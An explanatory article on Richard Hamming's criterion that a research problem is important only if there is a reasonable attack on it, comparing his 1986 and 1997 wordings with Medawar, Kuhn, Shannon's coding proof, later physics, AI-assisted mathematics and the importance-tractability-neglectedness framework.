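# Hamming's criterion: a problem is important only if there is a reasonable attack on it

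## What did Hamming say makes a problem important?

The American mathematician Richard Hamming (1915–1998) said that a problem is important for a researcher only if there is a reasonable attack on it. An attack is a definite way to start on the problem that has some prospect of progress, even if it does not guarantee a solution. Hamming ran computing machines at Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bomb, and then spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. There he pioneered error-correcting codes, which let a machine detect and repair mistakes in the data it receives. Writers on how to choose research problems often quote his criterion, and some have applied it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

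### The talk and the chemistry table

Hamming stated the criterion on 7 March 1986, in a talk to about 200 staff and visitors at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a telephone research company where many of his former colleagues then worked. He wanted to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions and most are forgotten. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) traced his interest in this question to Los Alamos, where he
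worked near Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, envied them, and wondered what separated "those who do and those who might have done". He had given versions of the talk since at least 1979, according to the notes in Gwern.net's edition, but people mostly quote the 1986 version, which J. F. Kaiser of Bellcore transcribed from tape.

Hamming begins the part of his talk about choosing problems with a story about lunch at Bell Labs. He ate with the physicists until the best of them left the table after a Nobel Prize and a promotion. He then joined the chemists and began asking, "What are the important problems of your field?" After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and they did not expect it to lead to anything important, and the chemists stopped welcoming him.

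Hamming made the remark in the spring. In the fall, McCall stopped him in the hall and told him that it had bothered him and that he had thought about it all summer. McCall had not changed his research, but he said the thinking had been "well worthwhile". A couple of months later he became head of his department, and he later joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard anyone in science mention the other chemists at the table, which he attributed to their inability to ask themselves his question.

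This evidence is thin. It is one man's recollection of his colleagues, and it shifts even within the talk. In the discussion afterwards, Hamming said he left the chemistry table because it, too, had lost its best people. McCall certainly rose. President George H. W. Bush chose him in 1989 to chair a national commission on superconductivity, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Picks Chairman for Superconductivity Panel* identified him as director of the Chemical Research Laboratory at AT&T Bell Laboratories. But a chemist who spends a summer thinking over an awkward question might well have risen without it, and McCall rose while doing the research he was already doing. Hamming could say of the others only that he had not heard their names.

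### The passage on attacks

Hamming said a problem becomes important when "you have a reasonable attack", and that "it's not the consequence that makes a problem important". He gave this criterion straight after the story about the chemists. People who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, he said, but the phrase "important problem" needs care. His examples were time travel, teleportation and antigravity. He called them the outstanding problems in physics "in a certain sense", because a solution would guarantee a Nobel Prize and any sum of money one cared to mention. But he said "they are not important problems because we do not have an attack", and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them in his time there.

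The three examples suit the argument well because each has about as large a payoff as anyone could imagine. If a physicist still has no good reason to spend a career on one of them, a small payoff cannot be why. The argument assumes the audience agrees that Bell Labs was right not to work on antigravity, though few in the room are likely to have objected.

Hamming used "important" in two senses within a few sentences. He called the three problems outstanding because of what a solution would be worth, then said they were not important, meaning that they didn't deserve a researcher's time now. His criterion concerns only the second sense.

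The fairest reading of Hamming seems to be that a problem needs a reasonable attack to be important, however large its consequences, but that an attack alone is not enough. Taken literally, his 1986 wording would make every routine exercise important, because routine exercises come with a method. He cannot have meant this, because he went straight on to complain that most scientists do not work on important problems "in that sense", and described the average scientist as doing "routine safe work" on problems the scientist himself believes will not be important. Such a scientist has an attack but no payoff, so the complaint makes sense only if an important problem needs both.

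Hamming did not keep strictly to this criterion. A little later in the talk, he said that most great scientists carry around 10 to 20 important problems "for which they are looking for an attack". By the criterion, a problem still waiting for an attack is not yet important, so he had apparently gone back to judging importance by payoff. The inconsistency does little harm to his advice, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating one sentence of an informal talk as a definition.

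Hamming also offered little evidence for the criterion. Nobody at Bell Labs had tried the three problems, so they don't show what happens to people who work without an attack. A 1993 written version of the talk, quoted in the notes to the annotated transcript, adds one real case. Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory of physics and died without significant results. Hamming tentatively concluded that Einstein had attacked the problem too early, "or perhaps it was the wrong problem". The same notes quote a 1995 lecture in which Hamming told students to study successes and not failures. That method misses scientists who chose problems with a good attack and still got nowhere, and it is hard to know how much the criterion helps without counting them.

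### The 1997 wording

Hamming (1997) retold all this in the last chapter of *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, a book based on the course he taught at the Naval Postgraduate School after leaving Bell Labs. In this version he moved the criterion three pages away from the lunch story and softened nearly all of it.

| | 1986 talk | 1997 book |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the three physics problems | "never worked on" at Bell Labs in his time | "seldom worked on" |
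| What physicists lack | an attack | more than a "few clues as to how to start" |
| The attack a problem needs | "reasonable" | "possible" |
| What the attack contributes | it makes the problem important | it is "partly" why the problem is important |

The word "partly" makes the largest difference. The 1986 wording requires an attack, so a problem without one isn't important, whatever is at stake. Under the 1997 wording, an attack is one contribution to a problem's importance, so a problem with an enormous payoff and very few clues could still deserve some of a researcher's attention. Importance also becomes a matter of degree. This removes the difficulty with the 10 to 20 problems that, according to the book, great people "regard as basic and of great importance" but don't yet know how to solve.

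"A problem is important partly because there is a possible attack on it," Hamming wrote, "and not because of its inherent importance." This makes the attack only part of the reason and rules out inherent importance, but doesn't give the rest of the reason. Hamming's *You and Your Research* (1986), a booklet on a University of Texas website, instead has "not just because of its inherent importance". With "just", the sentence is coherent, and importance depends on both the attack and the payoff. Hamming probably meant this by "partly", though an editor may have added "just". The booklet's cover carries the date of the talk, but its text is the book chapter, apparently from a later reissue by Stripe Press, so a reader who trusts the cover will take the milder statement for the one he made in 1986.

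### Fame, impact or both

Both wordings leave open how to judge the payoff, and Hamming refused to settle it. He urged his listeners to do significant work "however you define significant" and said they knew what he meant.

Hamming's readers disagree about what he meant by "important". *The Hamming Question* (2019), a short reference post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, quotes both the lunch story and the criterion. In the comments, one reader argued that Hamming was explaining how to succeed as a scientist, measured by promotions, publications and reputation, and was not talking about the impact of the problems themselves. Much in the transcript supports this view. Hamming explained importance in terms of Nobel Prizes and money, judged McCall by his promotion and academy membership, and talked at length about selling one's results and dressing to suit the audience.

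Another commenter replied that the talk could not be about professional success, because Hamming described success as something that ruins scientists. Hamming did say that Walter Brattain, one of the inventors of the transistor, could work only on great problems after winning the Nobel Prize, and that fame "did Shannon in", referring to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. But the reply is weak, since a person can want a distinguished career and still warn that early fame cuts it short. Hamming gave better evidence for the commenter's view when he said that the value lies more in the struggle than in the result, and that success and fame are "sort of dividends". The commenter who had begun the argument later conceded that Hamming treated reputation and promotion as signs of being on the right track, not as the goal.

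The replying commenter took "important" to mean having an impact. That fits Hamming's habit of keeping Friday afternoons for large questions, such as how computers would change science. But he had in mind effects on science and on AT&T. His examples of great work were relativity and information theory, and he never ranked problems in the talk by how much good a solution would do. Another commenter said that for most academics "important" means what academia acknowledges as important, or at best what is intrinsically interesting, while for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, it means having a positive influence on the world. Hamming's use of the word is much closer to the academics' use.

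After rereading the text, one reader concluded that Hamming meant all of the following: having a substantial impact on the world, having a successful career, and becoming a better scientist and person. This interpretation fits the sources best. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1993) described great research both as work that "will get wide recognition" and as research that "will matter in the long run", and he did not suggest that the two conflict.

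The dispute matters less to the criterion than it might seem, at least at first. As one commenter pointed out, a person who wants to affect the world needs a reasonable attack just as much as a person who wants a prize. The two goals lead to different results when a problem has no reasonable attack. A physicist who passes over antigravity for the sake of a career gives up very little, but when someone passes over a danger to other people because nobody knows how to start on it, the danger remains. A commenter who thought no reasonable attack on alignment existed argued that people had to try anyway because the possible consequences were so great.

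### The question without the criterion

Many people who repeat Hamming's lunch-table questions leave out the warning that followed them. What they call the Hamming question usually asks people to name the most important problems of their field and then explain why they are working on something else. Hamming is partly responsible for the second part, because in his 1997 book he summed up his challenge to the chemists as asking why they were "not working on and thinking about the important problems". The question he reported in 1986 does not include the word "most", although another post on the forum, *Research Hamming Questions*, gives the version with "most" as his original. The addition matters a little, because a person who has to name the single most important problem will tend to rank problems by payoff. Time travel would rank high on that basis, but Hamming's criterion excludes it because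 there is no reasonable attack on it.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, changed the story more. A commenter on *The Hamming Question* quoted the account in CFAR's 2016 handbook. In it, Hamming sits down with strangers in the cafeteria, asks about their daily work, and steers the conversation to the great unsolved problems of their profession. Once they are talking passionately, he asks why they are not working on those problems. According to the handbook, he inspired some colleagues to "make major shifts in focus". The quoted account does not mention whether a problem needs a reasonable attack to be important.

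The transcript does not support the claimed shifts in focus. McCall is the only colleague whose response Hamming reported, and McCall said he had not changed his research. When someone in the comments asked for specific examples, they were given the McCall story, which a commenter called "startlingly weak". That commenter also objected that Hamming had credited his question with McCall's success merely because the success came afterwards. Both criticisms are fair. Other participants had heard different versions of the story. In one, Hamming asked all the questions on a single day, and in another he asked one a week for three weeks, so the story had evidently changed a good deal in the retelling.

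CFAR also applied the question to people's lives. The post quotes a report by the AI researcher Vika Krakovna on a weekend workshop where twelve participants asked themselves and each other what the important problems in their lives were, and what was stopping them from working on those problems. On the last day the group guessed at each person's biggest bottlenecks, and Krakovna found even the guesses of people who hardly knew her surprisingly accurate. Another participant in the exercises wrote that, over several years, the exercises had helped in noticing neglected problems. These reports of personal benefit have little bearing on whether Hamming was right about research.

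One commenter objected to extending Hamming's question beyond science. The commenter argued that trained scientists can take up almost any problem in their field if they have funding, and that a scientific problem everyone neglects can usually wait. Scientists are also after knowledge, so it makes sense for them to ask which solution would yield the most of it. Elsewhere in life, somebody has to keep doing the less important tasks, and people often have goals that can't be compared on a single scale. The post's author largely agreed, and called CFAR's version "fairly importantly a different question than the one Hamming was asking". The author would extend Hamming's question only to what most needs doing in a field one knows deeply, which could include building institutions as well as doing research.

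## What counts as a reasonable attack, and how does a problem come to have one?

Hamming's criterion depends on the word "attack", but he never defined it, so readers have to infer its meaning from how he used it. In the 1986 talk, he described great scientists who notice a new idea and say that it "bears on this problem". He told his listeners to work on important problems and that "you should have an idea". He also admitted that when scientists drop everything to follow such an idea, "lots of times it doesn't work out". In the 1997 book, he wrote of waiting for a "clue".

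These remarks suggest that an attack needs a definite start and some prospect of progress. The start is definite if the researcher can name the first calculation or experiment. The attack has some prospect of progress if there is reason to expect the result to bear on the problem. A physicist could start on antigravity by weighing spinning tops, but this would not be an attack without a theory that connects spin with weight.

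An attack is less than a known solution, since a problem with a known solution needs only labour. It is also more than confidence that the problem can be solved. Hamming used to promise colleagues an answer by Tuesday without "any idea how to do it", and by Sunday night he was thinking very hard. He sometimes failed, but was surprised how often he succeeded, probably because the requests resembled computing jobs he had done before. In the book, he warned that past successes convince very creative people that they can solve any problem, and that scientists who cannot drop a wrong problem may be stuck with it for the rest of their careers.

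### Soluble problems and puzzles

The British biologist Peter Medawar, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on immunity, gave similar advice two decades before Hamming's talk. He gave it in a review of Arthur Koestler's book *The Act of Creation*, reprinted in *The Art of the Soluble* (Medawar, 1967). According to a reader's summary on LibraryThing's page for Medawar's book, Koestler had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions. Medawar replied that nobody admires a scientist for failing at problems beyond his competence. "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve," he wrote, in a passage that *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 2008) quotes at length.

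Medawar's standard is stricter than Hamming's, because a scientist must expect to solve the problem, whereas an attack may only promise progress. Medawar also separated a problem's importance from its solubility. He wrote that some of the most important biological problems were not yet on the agenda of practical research, which is a contradiction under Hamming's 1986 wording because it makes importance depend on having a reasonable attack. Their practical advice about what to work on is nearly the same, but Medawar's vocabulary seems clearer.

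In his answer to Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), the evolutionary biologist George Williams concluded from Medawar's phrase that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important. But for the question he would like to ask, he required only that "I (or someone) would have some hope of solving it". This condition is weaker, and close to Hamming's. The words in brackets also matter, because a person with the right training or equipment can have an attack on a problem when a colleague has none.

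Medawar thought a problem's solubility could change. He described research as the art of "making difficult problems soluble by devising means of getting at them", so finding the attack is part of the scientist's job.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn set a stricter condition, though he was describing how scientists behave, not advising them. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn compared ordinary research to jigsaws and crosswords. A problem is a puzzle in his sense only if it has an assured solution and if rules limit both the acceptable answers and the steps towards them. He asked readers to imagine a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Someone might put it together, but nobody can count on doing so, so failure is not evidence that the player lacks skill. For the same reason, Kuhn thought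 that a cure for cancer or a lasting peace was often not a puzzle.

According to Kuhn, a paradigm is the body of accepted theory, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. While scientists take it for granted, they can assume that certain problems have solutions, and to a great extent they accept only those problems as scientific. Kuhn saw a drawback, which is that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that cannot be stated in terms of the paradigm's concepts and instruments.

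Cancer had a reasonable attack before anyone could promise that a cure existed. In 1948 Sidney Farber reported that the drug aminopterin produced temporary remissions in children with leukaemia. Doctors then had a definite next step, which was to try related drugs and combinations of them. Cancer therefore passed Hamming's test, though it failed Kuhn's, which requires assurance that a solution exists.

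Hamming took from Kuhn the idea that a settled field has accepted problems and accepted methods of attacking them. He criticized workers in such fields for elaborating them endlessly and ignoring whatever contradicts their assumptions. Attacks are easy to find in a settled field, but they tend to lead to small results.

### How attacks arise

The great scientists Hamming describes keep 10 to 20 problems in mind. When a new idea bears on one of them, they drop other work and pursue it. His criterion is therefore a rule about what to work on now, and it leaves a scientist free to think about anything. Keeping a problem in mind takes very little time compared with working on it for years, and a person who has already thought it through will recognise a useful idea sooner.

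Hamming illustrated the danger of being slow with a story he could not vouch for. A friend from Los Alamos told him that physicists at Berkeley had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but they were busy building more equipment and did not analyse the data in time, so the Europeans discovered fission first.

The idea that makes an attack possible often comes from outside the field. Hamming gave the example of archaeologists, who dated their finds by unreliable estimates of how long they had taken to be buried, until physics supplied carbon dating. He doubted that archaeologists would ever have thought of it. Because a problem can gain an attack without anyone working on it, there is a good argument for waiting, provided that somebody is watching for useful ideas from other fields.

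A researcher can also change the problem. In Hamming's early years at Bell Labs, people wrote programs in raw binary, and the usual way to produce many programs was to hire what he called an "acre of programmers". Bell Labs was not going to give him one. He considered moving to a West Coast aircraft company that would, but he preferred the people at Bell Labs. After some weeks he asked himself why, if he believed that machines could manipulate symbols, he did not make them write the programs. He had a way to start on automatic programming, and success there would serve the same purpose as the extra staff.

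In his other main example, by contrast, Hamming had an attack from the start, and changing the problem made solving it more valuable. He was running a large military simulation on an IBM 701, an early digital computer, using what he called an ugly method of solving the equations. He realised that specialists in the older analogue machines would search his report for flaws, and that he was really demonstrating that digital machines could beat theirs. So he devised a cleaner method, which people used for some years.

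Changing a problem can also mean abandoning it. Kuhn described how eighteenth-century scientists failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested altering the law of gravity at small distances, but Kuhn held that this would have defined a new puzzle instead of solving the old one. In 1750 one of them found how to apply the existing laws successfully. Whether a changed problem still counts as the old one depends on what people wanted from the solution. Hamming still got the programs he wanted after changing his problem, but altering the law of gravity would not have shown the scientists whether Newton's laws explained the moon.

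Hamming observed that many scientists who could not solve a problem began to study why, and that some got an important result from doing so. In the classic case, inventors never managed to build a perpetual motion machine, but in 1824 Sadi Carnot assumed that such a machine was impossible and used that to derive a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine.

Studying why something is impossible can also reveal a way round it, because every proof of impossibility rests on assumptions. Hamming told of a patent office that rejected a method for lifting water more than 33 feet because this was impossible according to the textbooks. The inventor then lifted water to the roof of the office's building with a device that used standing waves, which the examiners had not considered.

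### Shannon's random code

Hamming's favourite example of courage was his office mate Shannon's proof that reliable communication is possible over a noisy channel. The proof also shows how an attack can appear partway through the work. Hamming sets out the argument for a simple case.

Suppose a channel flips each bit independently with a probability Q below one half. The sender has M possible messages and gives each one a codeword, a string of n bits. About nQ of the n bits will arrive flipped. The receiver considers every string that differs from the received one in at most n(Q + ε) places, where ε is a small margin. Hamming pictures this set of strings as a sphere. Decoding succeeds if the sphere contains the sent codeword and no other.

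For large enough n, the chance δ that the right codeword falls outside the sphere is as small as one likes. The hard part is keeping the other codewords out of the sphere, and nobody knew how to arrange them to do this, because error-correcting codes did not yet exist.

Shannon arranged them by chance, as if tossing a coin for every bit of every codeword. This gives 2^(nM) equally likely code books. He then asked for the average error over all of them. In that average, each wrong codeword is equally likely to be any of the 2^n possible strings, so its chance of landing in the sphere is simply the share of all strings that the sphere contains. The sphere holds at most 2^(nH(Q + ε)) strings, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). Adding up the chances for all the wrong codewords gives

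average probability of error ≤ δ + M × 2^(−n[1 − H(Q + ε)]).

The capacity of the channel is C = 1 − H(Q) bits of message per bit sent, or about 0.53 when the channel flips one bit in ten. If the sender sends at a rate a little below capacity, then for a small enough ε the second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average error rate across the code books can therefore be made as low as desired. At least one code book must do as well as the average, so a good code exists.

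Shannon had proved that good codes exist without finding one. Hamming pointed out that the codewords have to be very long, and that describing a random code book takes about as much space as listing all its entries, so the proof gave engineers nothing they could build. They knew a solution existed, as Kuhn required, but still needed an attack on the practical problem. Practical codes that came close to capacity drew wide attention only in 1993, when Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes.

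### Does an attack look reasonable only afterwards?

Shannon's proof raises a question about what "reasonable" means. In his 1986 account, Hamming said that Shannon did not know what to do, so he made a random code, got stuck, and then asked "the impossible question" of what the average random code would do. Hamming thought only a man of "infinite courage" would have dared to ask it. Shannon may not have had a reasonable attack if sensible colleagues must approve of it beforehand. But if we call his attack reasonable because it worked, the criterion can't help anyone who is still choosing a problem.

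Hamming saw colleagues misjudge an attack. When Bill Pfann of Bell Labs came to him with zone melting, a way of purifying materials, Hamming asked around and found that Pfann's own department thought little of him or the idea. Pfann later won all the prizes in the field, and the method proved essential for making transistors. Scientists also overlook attacks already available to them. Max Perutz, who worked out the structure of haemoglobin, wrote in *science and the stars* in the London Review of Books that whatever he discovered he "could have discovered years earlier".

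These stories are biased, since nobody collects the dismissed ideas that came to nothing. Hamming knew this, and warned that experts who go looking for the one outsider with the right idea will probably spend their lives searching in vain.

The objection changes how one should apply the criterion but does not refute it. A researcher can judge an attack in advance by asking what the first step would require and what it would reveal. Shannon's averaging idea does well by that standard, because a mathematician could try the calculation with pencil and paper and soon see whether it led anywhere. The objection is stronger for the period before he had the idea, when he was working on a problem without an attack. One could say that he was only thinking about the problem, but in mathematics that is hardly different from working on it. In a field where work requires a laboratory and a staff, the difference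 is large, and Hamming's advice to wait makes more sense.

### Time travel, teleportation and antigravity since 1986

Physicists have since published serious work on all three of Hamming's examples, so one can check how well his judgement held up.

Teleportation seems at first to refute Hamming. *Teleporting an Unknown Quantum State via Dual Classical and Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Channels* (Bennett et al., 1993) showed how to transfer a particle's exact quantum state to a distant particle. The sender and receiver first share a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that no classical system can match. The sender jointly measures the original particle and her half of the pair, gets one of four results, and sends that result to the receiver as two ordinary bits. The receiver then performs the operation corresponding to that result on his half, which takes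 on the original state. The measurement destroys the state of the original particle, and the receiver has nothing useful until the two bits arrive.

But quantum teleportation moves no matter, and the receiver needs a particle waiting at the other end. The paper solved a narrower problem than the one Hamming had in mind, and there is still no reasonable attack on moving an object or a person. The result grew out of a question that two of the authors, Asher Peres and William Wootters, had raised about how well separated observers can identify a quantum state, not out of a search for a way to move objects. The method used only quantum mechanics that physicists already had in 1986, so the attack on this narrower problem could have been found when Hamming spoke.

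Two years after the talk, physicists found a way to attack a theoretical question about time travel. The astronomer Carl Sagan had asked the physicist Kip Thorne for a plausible way to cross space in a novel, which led Thorne to study wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant regions. In *Wormholes, Time Machines, and the Weak Energy Condition*, Morris, Thorne and Yurtsever (1988) then argued that anyone able to keep a wormhole open could turn it into a time machine by moving one mouth away at nearly the speed of light and bringing it back. Less time would pass for the moving mouth, so a traveller could enter one mouth and come out of the other at an earlier time.

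Holding the wormhole open requires matter with negative energy density, and the paper left open whether quantum theory allows enough of it. Physicists still had no way to start building a time machine, but they could now calculate whether the laws of nature forbid one, which fits Hamming's advice to study why a thing can't be done.

Antigravity did attract money, though not at Bell Labs. The businessman Roger Babson set up the Gravity Research Foundation in 1948 and offered prizes for essays on how to block gravity. Bryce DeWitt won first prize in 1953 with *New Directions for Research in the Theory of Gravitation*, which dismissed gravity shields and called for work on basic theory. Agnew Bahnson, an industrialist who hoped for antigravity, then helped fund an institute for DeWitt in North Carolina. Richard Feynman argued at the institute's 1957 conference that gravitational waves carry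 energy. Donors interested in antigravity, which had no reasonable attack, thus funded work on other problems that did.

New equipment later provided an attack on one part of the antigravity question. Some physicists had wondered whether antimatter might fall upwards, but in 1986 nobody had made an atom of antihydrogen, the antimatter counterpart of hydrogen. *Observation of the effect of gravity on the motion of antimatter* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the ALPHA collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, released antihydrogen from a vertical magnetic trap, most of it left through the bottom. The team estimated a downward acceleration of 0.75 times that of ordinary matter, with uncertainties wide enough to include the normal value. They ruled out an upward push as strong as normal gravity, which closed off one possible route to antigravity.

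Forty years later, Hamming is therefore still right about the problems as he meant them. But a scientist who took his verdict as a reason to ignore all research with the same name would have missed some very good physics.

### Using AI to look for attacks

For most of the history of mathematics, finding out whether a problem had an attack took months of an expert's time. With AI, a first try takes little effort. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

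The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Including progress in the count suits Hamming's criterion, because an attack need only offer a prospect of progress. Each success shows that the problem had an attack within reach of existing knowledge, whatever mathematicians had thought of its chances. A failure shows much less, because one prompt is a brief attempt, and a longer run or a stronger model might succeed on the same problem.

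A mathematician with 20 problems in reserve no longer has to wait for a clue and can retry all 20 whenever a better model comes out. Not every field should expect the same. Attempts that take little effort are valuable in mathematics because people can find and discard the bad ones. Mathematicians can check a proof, and often a computer can do it for them. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

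Kuhn's example of a lasting peace has no such check. A model could write 4,000 peace plans as easily as 4,000 attempted proofs, and many of the plans might look like reasonable attacks. Somebody would still have to decide which plans made progress, perhaps by trying them for years. OpenAI's 9% is a success rate for mathematics problems, so we can't use it to estimate how many problems have an attack in fields where nobody can tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one.

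## How does the criterion differ from multiplying importance by tractability?

Effective altruists usually compare problems by estimating how important, tractable and neglected each one is and multiplying the estimates. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work is likely to produce, and neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives. Under both this method and Hamming's criterion, it counts against a problem if nobody knows how to solve it. But Hamming's 1986 wording rules out any problem without a reasonable attack, however great the benefit of solving it, while a large enough benefit can make up for very low tractability when the estimates are multiplied.

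### The three factors

The formula appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The organisation, which advises people on careers that do good, wants to know how much good one more dollar or one more year of work on a problem would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so it splits the quantity into three parts:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
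- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, so solving each 1% of it is worth 10 units. Suppose also that people now spend $1 million a year on the problem, and that doubling that would solve 10% of it. If progress is proportional to the extra spending, a 1% increase costs $10,000 and solves 0.1% of the problem, which does 1 unit of good.

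80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, so that people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem gets 8 points for tractability if doubling the work would solve all of it, and 0 points if doubling the work would solve 0.01% of it. The scale has no score for a problem that nobody knows how to start on, because its tractability would be zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding minus infinity to the total would exclude the problem, as Hamming's criterion does.

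Importance runs from 0 to 16 points, so it can easily outweigh tractability. Eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics gets 16 points, and sparing American teachers five minutes of needless red tape a day gets 6. If both problems are equally neglected, the first scores higher, 16 to 14, even when it has the lowest tractability score and the second has the highest.

The organisation warns that even with a hugely important and neglected problem, "there might simply be very little we can do about it". Its example is ageing, which contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health but which many scientists believe is very hard to solve. It calls this difficulty a major reason against working on ageing now, but adds that the problem's other advantages could offset it. Under Hamming's 1986 wording, other advantages can't make up for the lack of a reasonable attack.

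### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has a year to spend and three problems to choose from. A is worth 10 and has a 1 in 2 chance of success. B is worth 1,000 and has a 1 in 50 chance. C is worth 1,000,000 but has no known attack. A year's search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an attack, which would then have a 1 in 10 chance of success. These chances are for one researcher's year, so they already account for other people's work, and we don't need a separate number for neglectedness.

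| Problem | Payoff | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| C, if the search succeeds 1 time in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| C, if the search succeeds 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 |

The 1986 wording excludes C in both cases and leaves the researcher to choose between A and B. Multiplying importance by tractability ranks C first in one case and last in the other. The 1997 wording, in which a possible attack is only part of what makes a problem important, is compatible with multiplying the two. One commenter on *The Hamming Question* took even the 1986 talk to mean that tractability matters as much as the payoff.

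The two rules therefore disagree when the stakes are very large, and the answer then depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. C ties with B if the search has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, and with A if the chance is 1 in 20,000. A fourfold drop in the estimate moves C from the top of the list to the bottom, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell those two chances apart for a search that nobody has tried.

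A defender of the product can reply that a rough estimate is better than treating the chance as zero, which is right if the estimate has some basis, such as a list of ideas to try or a record of similar searches. But a researcher with such a list can name a first step and has some reason to expect progress, so he arguably has an attack on the smaller problem of finding an attack on C. Hamming could then let him start. If he has no such basis, the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and the payoff of 1,000,000 multiplies any error in it. The cutoff seems to me most useful in that case, as protection against choosing a problem because its payoff is large.

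### How much does tractability vary?

Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that people exaggerate differences in tractability. He assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If one doubling has a 10% chance of solving a baseline problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance.

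Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory do better than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he expects humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At the other end, doubling the resources would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important, neglected problems are rarely that easy to solve. Most problems worth considering therefore have a tractability between 1% and 100% per doubling of resources, a hundredfold range.

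The argument depends heavily on logarithmic returns. They make sense for a single problem when nobody knows how much work it needs, so that it is as likely to need between 1 and 2 years as between 100 and 200. Each doubling of the total work then adds the same chance of success. For whole fields, Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, imagined many separate problems with difficulties spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and no link between difficulty and benefit. Solving all the problems in each tenfold range of difficulty then takes about ten times as much work as the range before, for roughly the same total benefit. He warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and he excluded fields where one discovery is worth far more than the rest.

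A commenter on Kwa's post called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about how the problem works. When COVID-19 appeared, anyone could see that doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not produce and distribute a vaccine, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well.

Physicists know a good deal about why Hamming's three examples are hard. Kwa quotes Hamming's passage on them to introduce the exceptions to his own hundredfold range, which are problems that may be impossible in theory or that have no plan of attack. He gives teleportation as an example of both. The laws of physics might forbid it, and even if they don't, a researcher would first have to study other physics in the hope of finding a new theory that allows it, which Kwa thinks is unlikely to work.

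The same reasoning applies to antigravity and building a time machine. Kwa requires that a thousandfold increase in resources give at least a 10% chance of success. If the chance that antigravity is physically possible is below 10%, no amount of work can meet this requirement. All three problems, as Hamming meant them, probably fall outside the range, though the narrower questions that physicists have since answered under the same names may fall inside it.

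Kwa's argument therefore does not refute Hamming's criterion, and it gives some support to using a cutoff. Payoffs vary far more than a hundredfold, so the payoff will often determine which problem to choose among those that have an attack. In the worked example, A is 25 times as likely to succeed as B, but B is worth 100 times as much. A researcher who discards problems without an attack and then compares payoffs will often reach the same answer as one who multiplies.

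Skipping the first step can badly distort an estimate, as Lizka Vaintrob (2025) showed in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough estimates of this kind. In her example, supporters of a plan to vaccinate 100 people redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom they have almost no way of reaching. Importance rises by a factor of about 1,000, and neglectedness hardly changes. If they assume that tractability can fall by a factor of at most 100, the plan now looks ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people. Vaintrob recommends counting only the part of a problem that people can affect, which amounts to applying Hamming's criterion to each part separately.

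### Leaving the most important problem to others

A commenter on *The Hamming Question* never understood why Hamming's challenge to the chemists was supposed to be hard to answer, since the obvious reason for not working on the most important problem is diminishing returns. If many able people already work on it, one more may achieve more on a problem that is less important but more neglected. If returns are logarithmic and two problems are equally tractable, a newcomer achieves only a tenth as much on the one that is ten times as important but has 100 times as many people working on it.

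Others in the thread thought the answer could serve as an excuse. One said people give reasons such as "it's too hard" and "I don't think I am good enough" without checking whether those reasons are good. The original commenter replied that most scientists had already asked themselves the question, and would love to solve the biggest problem in their field if they thought they had a good shot at it.

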